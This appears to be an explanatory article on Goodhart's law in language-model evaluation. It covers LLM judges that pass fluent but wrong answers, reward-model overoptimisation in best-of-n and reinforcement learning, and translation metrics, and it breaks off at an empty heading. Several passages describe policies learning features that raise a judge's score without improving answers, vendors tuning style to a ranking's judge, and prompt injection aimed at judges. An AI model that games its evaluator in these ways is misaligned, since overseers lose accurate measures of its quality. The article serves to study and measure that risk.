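# Goodhart's law in language-model evaluation: why LLM judges pass fluent failures and how to measure the drift

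## Goodhart's law and the use of language models as judges

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people start using it as a target. It comes from monetary economics, but it applies wherever someone optimises a number that stands in for something harder to observe, including in the evaluation of language models. Much of what these models write has no answer key, so developers often have a second model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, score the text. They then use the scores to compare and train models and to pick outputs.

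*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asks two chatbots how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated itself. Vicuna-13B gave three tidy, numbered examples, the first of which warned that the purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans. This is backwards, because a central bank's bond purchases raise bond prices and lower yields, which tends to make borrowing cheaper. GPT-4, acting as the judge, reasonably preferred Vicuna's reply, but it also called the reply "relevant and accurate".

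The *outcome* is what an evaluation is meant to track, here a correct account of what bond purchases do. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the outcome, such as GPT-4's verdict. *Fluency* means the surface qualities of a text (wording, confidence, length, layout), as distinct from whether it is right. Anthropic makes the same distinction for software agents. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

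### Where the law comes from

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version of the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British monetary management.

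Goodhart's original remark was about monetary targets. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation looked for an intermediate quantity they could manage. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have loosened them somewhat anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. He also calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited empirical observation behind it. The law therefore began as a generalisation from a few countries over a few years, and anyone who applies it elsewhere still has to show that the breakdown happens there.

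The popular wording is more sweeping than Goodhart's. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities, gave the sentence its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops Goodhart's "statistical regularity" and "tend to". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* notes that she had examination performance in mind. The more a school or university expects good results, the less the results distinguish between students.

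Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea independently. He set it out in 1976, but earlier versions go back to 1969, so Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably has precedence. Campbell's law holds that any quantitative indicator people use for social decisions attracts "corruption pressures" and comes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test items.

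Campbell's second claim goes further than Goodhart's sentence or Strathern's. Applied to language models, it implies that answers might get worse because the model has learned to raise the judge's score. But the score might also stop being informative while the answers stay as good as they were, so evidence that the score has become uninformative is not evidence that the answers have got worse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

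Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so accepts anything with M above a threshold. They distinguish four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart arises from noise alone. If the score M equals the true value G plus a random error, the cases with the highest M will usually have both a high G and a positive error, so their true value will be lower than their score. The top-scoring summary out of fifty is probably good, but the judge has probably also overrated it. Only a perfect metric would avoid this problem.

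Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to reading a wind gauge at speeds above those it was built for. A judge that agreed with people about 200-word answers may give top marks to 3,000-word answers, even though nobody has checked its judgments at that length.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, without affecting the goal. For example, a developer might notice that longer answers score better and instruct the model to write at length, which raises the score without adding information. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimisation against learned scores, also uses length as its example: informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length itself.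 According to the study, this would look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. A gap between score and quality therefore does not by itself show which mechanism produced it.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. For example, a vendor that knows which model judges a public ranking can tune its chatbot's style to that judge. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "Cobra effects" in this category, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which colonial officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. In these cases the incentive itself creates the misdirected effort, much as it can when a model is trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect to observe adversarial effects because its models were not capable enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*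 (2026) describes judge prompts with extra rules against prompt injection, which is text in an answer written as an instruction to the judge. Preliminary experiments had revealed patterns that made these rules necessary.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the taxonomy, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force because, under normally distributed noise, the top-scoring output is still the best choice, and the score merely overstates how good it is. The other mechanisms can make further optimisation useless or harmful, so they are more relevant to whether a score can rise while the outcome gets worse.

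### How an LLM judge works

The judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. As *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes it, the prompt contains the user's question, one or more answers, the evaluation criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The model writes its verdict as text, and a program extracts the score or the choice.

A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the model to act as an expert evaluator and rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", giving its reasoning before the score. The single-score judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* returns only an integer from 0 to 9. Both methods combine several qualities into one number. A clear but wrong answer and a clumsy but correct one could both get a 6, and a reader couldn't distinguish them by the score.

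A rubric narrows this freedom by defining each score. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a five-point rubric for factual correctness runs from "mostly factually incorrect or misleading" at 1 to full accuracy and completeness at 5, and the prompt includes a reference answer as an example of a 5. But rubrics can introduce position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges lean towards score options in particular positions on the list, some towards the first and others towards the last.

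In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates this format with collecting preferences, and single scores with work that calls for an absolute judgment, such as grading a student's solution. Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the answers can also sway the result. Zheng and colleagues showed three judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%, though these models date from 2023 and the test was hard. To reduce the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues asked the judge twice with the answers swapped and counted a win only when both verdicts agreed.

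A reward model also evaluates answers. Developers train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to give the preferred ones higher scores. It usually gives no explanation, and its criteria come from its training data, whereas a prompted judge takes them from the prompt.

The main argument for LLM judges is cost. Rule-based checkers and measures of word overlap fail on open-ended questions, and human raters are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers and give a reason for each verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result supports using LLM judges, but it measures agreement with people's preferences, and people can also prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

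### Grounding and the two kinds of error

An *ungrounded judge* sees only the text it scores. A *grounded judge* also has something to check the text against: a reference answer, evidence, the result of running code, a record of what happened, or a rubric fitted to known outcomes. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of a reference answer on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 3 with a reference answer. The drop is large, but the sample is tiny.

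A *false pass* is accepting a wrong answer or a failed task, and a *false fail* is rejecting a correct answer or a successful task. The table uses invented counts for 200 answers.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 114 | 36 (false passes) | 150 |
| Judge fails it | 6 (false fails) | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge's verdicts match the truth on 158 answers, an agreement rate of 79%. That rate alone doesn't show that the judge passes 36 of the 80 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 45%, or that it gives a 75% pass rate to a model that is right 60% of the time.

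LLM judges can also fail correct answers more often than they pass wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts with those of human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. The judge and the raters agreed in 88.3% of cases. The judge passed a wrong answer in 0.9% of all cases and failed a correct one in 10.8%, which works out to about 3% of the wrong answers and 15% of the correct ones. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

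A judge's strictness depends partly on its instructions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o received the correct answer and an incorrect one, and was told to mark a response correct if any part of it matched the correct answer. On a sample of 235 responses, it agreed with one human rater 90.2% of the time and with another 86.0% of the time. However, the raters applied the same criteria, so these figures cannot show whether the rule itself was too generous.

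### Three uses of a score

The damage these errors do depends on how people use the score, especially how hard they select or train for a high one.

A judge's score is under the least pressure when it is only reported, because no output changes as a result. A mistake then biases only the published number. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) grades short answers with a strict judge that accepts differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing, but not synonyms. During development, many models gave the same valid synonym and were wrongly failed because it was missing from the list of accepted answers. Adding such synonyms to the list fixes the error. Reported scores can still mislead badly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. Claude 4 Sonnet produced over 3,500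 words containing contradictions and invented legal provisions, and another model's automatic grading differed substantially from the human examiners' assessments.

Selecting by a judge's score puts more optimization pressure on that score, whether a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several answers to one question or chooses between whole systems. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Chatbot Arena Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with baseline answers from another version of GPT-4. Its results tracked human votes better than those of other common automatic benchmarks. But selecting by score favours whatever the judge overrates, and once a ranking matters to vendors, they have a reason to find out what that is.

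Training on the score applies the most pressure. In one baseline from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the model o3-mini grades each response without a rubric, and a linear formula turns the grade into a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes many answers, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make higher-reward answers more likely. Over many rounds, any feature that reliably raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it serves the outcome. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* attributes the growing interest in rubric-based judging to its usefulness for training in fields where answers are otherwise hard to verify. Training therefore tends to put the most pressure on judges whose errors are hardest to catch.

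The invented table shows how this could happen. Suppose training leaves the 120 correct answers unchanged and fixes none of the 80 wrong ones, but the model learns to phrase 30 of the 44 rejected wrong answers so that the judge accepts them. The pass rate rises from 75% to 90% and the false-pass rate rises from 45% to 82.5%, while the share of correct answers stays at 60%.

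## Selecting outputs by a learned score

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It is the simplest way to optimize a proxy. The model's weights don't change, so any change in quality comes from the selection, and in simple cases one can calculate how much of the increase in score reflects better quality.

### When the error is only noise

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a learned score equals that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If a developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will average about 2.50 but its true quality will average only about 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is real.

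The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The scores spread more widely than this because they add two independent quantities. Their variance is 2 and their standard deviation 1.41, and 1.77 × 1.41 is 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so each accounts for half of the winner's lead. More generally, if quality and error are independent, normal and average zero, then

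expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the variance of the scoring error is four times the variance of true quality, only a fifth of the gain in score is a gain in quality. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then has a score of 3.95 but a true quality of 0.79.

This is regressional Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the formula and shows that a higher score always means a higher expected quality, because the fraction is always positive. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain a case in which the outcome gets worse. With equal variances, the top-scoring of 1,000 answers has a score of 4.58 and a true quality of 2.29.

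### Errors that make quality fall

Quality can fall if the error's distribution has a different shape, or if the error depends on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses both possibilities. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the value grows, as with financial returns. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to a very large total, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary.

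When a score's error has a much heavier tail than the quality, the highest scores come from unusually large errors on ordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the model's overall average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart" because the selected answers are eventually no better, on average, than answers drawn at random.

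Suppose the scorer in the first example also has a fault that adds a random bonus of between 10 and 1,000 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of the answer's quality.

| Answers drawn | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's quality, normal error | Winner's quality, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
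| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With 100 answers, the fault hardly matters because it usually affects none of them. With 10,000, it almost certainly affects several, and one of those gets the highest score. The bonus has an upper limit, so this error is not strictly heavy-tailed, but over this range it behaves much like a heavy-tailed error. A developer who checked the scorer on a few hundred answers would probably miss the problem.

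The other possibility does not require heavy-tailed errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is again standard normal, and the scorer is exact for answers with a quality above 1 or below −1. For answers in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But these middling answers are common, and a large positive error can give one a score that very few answers reach through quality alone. Accepting every answer that scores above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to about 0.34.

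The average in this example tends to 1 as the threshold keeps rising, because the accepted answers concentrate near the top of the middling range. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0. Their point still holds, since with independent normal error the average would grow without limit.

### A trusted model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true quality changes as language models of the GPT-3 generation are optimised against a learned score. To avoid the expense of collecting many human ratings throughout each run, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The model came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Its output is the *gold score*, the more trusted score that an experiment treats as the truth.

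The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

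Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as *overoptimisation*. With larger proxies, the gold score rose higher and fell more slowly. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

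One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, slightly more than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge".

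Results for single prompts are much noisier than the averages, but this one shows that the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment measured how far the proxies diverged from the gold model but could not measure how far the gold model diverged from human judgments, which the researchers name as their main limitation. The proxies and the gold model also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share faults that the gold score would not reveal. The models are now old and small, but a 2026 experiment repeated the design with LLM judges.

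### Distance from the starting model

To compare runs, the researchers needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the outputs of the optimised model have moved from those of the starting model. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of an output under the optimised model and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the starting model, then

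KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimised model more often produces outputs that were rare under the starting model. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

For best-of-*n* the divergence depends only on *n*:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

An output's rank *u* is the share of the starting model's outputs that score below it. For a single draw, *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws, its density is *n* × *u*^(*n*−1), because any of the *n* draws could be the best and the other *n* − 1 must all rank lower. The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of this density over the selected outputs, which is log *n* from the first factor minus (*n* − 1)/*n* from the second. This gives 1.84 nats for the best of 16,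 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Each doubling of *n* then adds only about 0.7 nats, so even selecting from a very large number of draws stays fairly close to the starting model.

The researchers wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, since KL behaves like a squared distance. They then looked for curves that fitted the gold scores and settled on these:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

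reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The starting model has a gold score of 0. The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and can vary with the size of the proxy and its training data.

The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola with slope *a* − 2*b* *d*. It peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold score is *a*²/(4*b*), and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 answers.

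For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*. It reaches zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, so the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where it equals *b* times *d*. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, and the researchers doubt that it holds near that point.

They found both curves by trial and error, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, but it also predicted the gold scores well up to *n* = 60,000. In their interpretation, noise alone makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers *a*, but it cannot bend the curve downwards. They attribute the bend, and so most of *b*, to extremal Goodhart, because selection reaches outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data.

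Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same gain, so a distance of 10 nats doesn't mean the same thing for both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier, though the researchers warn that other settings might give a different result. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail altogether when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy can shift a tiny share of its outputs to ones with extremely high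 scores. If those scores are high enough, this can raise the average reward by any amount while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues examined whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a small model built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, and a targeted search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards. This evidence points to light tails. But if the error in OpenAI's experiment had been light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score should have kept rising, and it did not. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error there depended on quality, so that strong optimisation brought out features that raised the proxy score and lowered the gold score. This seems plausible,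 but they did not test it on OpenAI's models, and they accept that those models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### A geometric account

Quality can also fall when the score contains no random error. Suppose a scorer gives an answer one point for each relevant fact and one for each sentence of padding. For the reader, each fact adds two points of value and each sentence of padding subtracts one. An optimiser that follows the steepest increase in score adds facts and padding at the same rate, so the value rises by one point with each pair. But the topic has only three relevant facts, and once the answer contains all three, only padding can still raise the score. With three facts and three sentences of padding, the score is 6 and the value is 3. Two more sentences of padding raise the score to 8 and lower the value to 1.

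If outputs are plotted by how many facts and how much padding they contain, the direction that raises the score fastest is about 72° from the direction that raises the value to the reader fastest. Because this angle is below 90°, a step that raises the score fastest also raises the value. When the facts run out, the path toward higher scores has to turn, and its new direction is about 117° from the direction that raises the value fastest, so further steps lower the value.

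*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same geometry applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function on this shape, so every reward function has a direction, as in the example. Optimisation follows the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then moves along that face to the next one. At each turn the true reward may start to fall, which is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

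To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues ran value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, in small grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and randomly generated ones. They blended random pairs of reward functions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This rate comes from random rewards in toy environments, so it isn't an estimate for language models. It does show that a fall is common but not inevitable, even when the proxy is plainly wrong.

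They also derive a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each stage, the developer measures the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved in the polytope. The optimiser should stop once this rate drops below sin θ times the rate in the proxy's own direction, because continuing would start to lower the reward under some reward function within the permitted angle.

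In the padding example, the score rises by 1.41 per unit along the diagonal and by 1 along the wall. With θ at 72°, the limit is 1.41 × sin 72°, or about 1.34, so the run ends at the wall, where the rate drops below the limit. If the developer could be sure that the angle was at most 30°, the limit would be 0.71 and the run could safely continue.

The rule prevented the true reward from falling in all their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the protection can fail completely.

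Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder. The states are all the texts the model might have written so far, too many to list, and the usual alternative of estimating occupancy from samples can take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The angle is also hard to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using a costly but trustworthy check, such as expert judgment, which amounts to auditing the proxy against outcomes.

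### Translations chosen by a metric

Machine translation researchers have long had human raters score fluency separately from adequacy, which is whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source. The field also relies heavily on learned metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings of quality. Developers use these metrics both to evaluate translations and to choose between candidates.

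*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tests two ways of choosing among 128 candidate translations that Gemini 1.0 Pro generated for each source text. Quality estimation picks the candidate that a metric scores highest against the source, without a reference translation. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the metric to score each candidate against all the others, as if the others were reference translations, and picks the one with the highest average. The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by taking the most likely next token at each step.

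Selecting translations with MetricX improved the average MetricX score, where lower is better, from 1.58 for greedy decoding to 0.66. Other learned metrics also scored these translations above the greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues then asked human raters to mark the errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. In their ratings, selection by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four combinations of metric and language pair it was significantly worse. The raters also found translations chosen by another metric, MetricX-QE, worse than greedy ones, even though six other learned metrics scored them higher. Evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection is therefore a weak safeguard, because similar metrics tend to make similar mistakes.

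Accuracy, this rating scheme's term for adequacy, got worse in most language pairs, while fluency generally improved in languages with plenty of training data. In one Chinese text, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go that afternoon. The greedy translation conveyed this correctly in slightly awkward English. MetricX and another metric, XCOMET-XXL, both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater penalized both translations 1 point for fluency and the selected one a further 10 points for inaccuracy. MetricX scored the selected translation as much better than the greedy one.

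The table gives average error points for three groups of texts, with lower figures being better.

| Texts | Method | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reviews, Chinese to English | Greedy | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| | Chosen by MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| Speech, English to German | Greedy | 1.21 | 1.77 | 0.61 | 3.59 |
| | Chosen by MetricX | 0.48 | 2.44 | 0.45 | 3.37 |
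| User reviews, English to German | Greedy | 0.57 | 2.32 | 0.77 | 3.66 |
| | Chosen by MetricX | 0.37 | 0.89 | 2.04 | 3.30 |

The trade-off is clear in the first two groups, which have fewer fluency errors but more accuracy errors. Accuracy improved a great deal in the third group, so the trade-off is only a tendency.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with MetricX is prone to this because it compares candidates with one another but not with the source, so a fluent mistake that appears in many candidates looks like a consensus. They note that studies from 2022 and 2023 found that people preferred translations selected this way. They think this is because older systems had more room to improve in fluency, whereas a modern language model already writes fluently, so selection mostly risks making its translations less accurate. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it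 directly. The ratings are also limited because only one person rated each translation and all the candidates came from one model.

Selecting by several metrics at once did better. The best method ranked the 128 candidates on each of a mixed group of metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters scored its choices significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and for the seller's reply it picked a clumsy but accurate version. This fits the normal-error example, where averaging four scores with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the true quality of the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58. Averaging would not reduce errors that the metrics share.

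*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a large annual translation competition that ranked systems automatically before sending the leading ones to human raters. For most languages, the automatic ranking combined two scores from LLM judges, which saw no reference translation, with three from learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in this ranking in all but one language pair. The human raters placed it considerably below the top systems and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first most often. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong entry, and the best of the systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness.

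Several teams had optimised against scores of the same kind. Eleven used MBR decoding, and some used the LLM-judge method from the ranking directly as a reward model. But Kocmi and colleagues do not report that Shy-hunyuan-MT did so. They list preference tuning among its training methods without saying where the preferences came from, so overoptimisation is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for its fall. For most language pairs the raters marked errors only as minor or major, without separating fluency from accuracy, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether its translations were fluent but wrong. Agreement between raters also varied widely, with correlations from 0.17 (English to Maasai) to 0.96 (English to Egyptian Arabic), but noise alone would be unlikely to push the same system down in so many languages.

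## Judging an answer without knowing the right one

The LLM judges in the WMT25 ranking scored translations without a reference translation. A judge that lacks the right answer may pass a wrong one for any of four reasons. The text may lack the fact needed to tell whether it is right. The judge may be unable to solve the problem. It may rely on fluency, which tends to go with correctness in ordinary text. Or it may favour text that is familiar or resembles its own. These causes overlap, and most experiments measure more than one, but using a more capable judge reduces some of them far more than others.

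### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge's accuracy depends on its own ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions for the study, each with a worked reference answer. In one pair, the first question is about how an accounting standard treats short or low-value leases, and the second is about how a particular telephone lease affects a set of year-end accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to those 40 questions, and before using them the researchers corrected the 15 that had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

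Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the financial professionals marked the financial ones. An answer with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases in which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, either grading a single answer or choosing between a correct and an incorrect one. Because people had marked the judges' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

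They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in the earlier invented table of 200 answers matches the truth 79% of the time. It passes 75% of the answers, and 60% are correct. Random verdicts at the same pass rate would therefore match the truth 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 55%, of the time. The judge's kappa is (0.79 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.53.

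The table gives kappa for four of the judges when they chose between two answers.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
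| | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Those questions are probably harder, but GPT-4o could grade answers to them once it had the right answer for comparison. A human-written reference raised its kappa on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83. When GPT-4o graded single answers, a reference raised kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it had got wrong.

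A common remedy is to have the judge solve the problem first, but the table shows that GPT-4o's own answer helped when it was correct and hurt when it was wrong. In single grading, though, a judge's own wrong answer had mixed effects. A small model with a good reference can match or beat a larger one without a reference. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references equalled GPT-4o without them on questions each model could answer itself, and did far better on the rest.

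The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own human-checked answers. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error while keeping the style. These wrong references mostly produced false fails, because judges marked down correct answers that disagreed with them. The 15 faulty references in MT-Bench suggest this is a practical risk for anyone who uses a model's unchecked answers as an answer key.

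Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found similar leniency in three languages. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human annotations generally supported the changes. One reason for the leniency may be that most answers look good in isolation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time, and their ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

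Judges do not always follow a reference, however. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade answers strictly against the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as one person's name for another's. With plausible replacements, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the replacement. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, so the judges erred because the reference conflicted with their beliefs, not because they misunderstood the task.

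This seems at odds with how well references worked for Krumdick and colleagues. Their references were true and included the full reasoning, which may be why the judges graded by them. A random replacement could be absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the correct answer to a question about goalkeepers. But a true reference can also conflict with what a judge learned in training, for example when the facts have since changed.

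### What the judge must be shown

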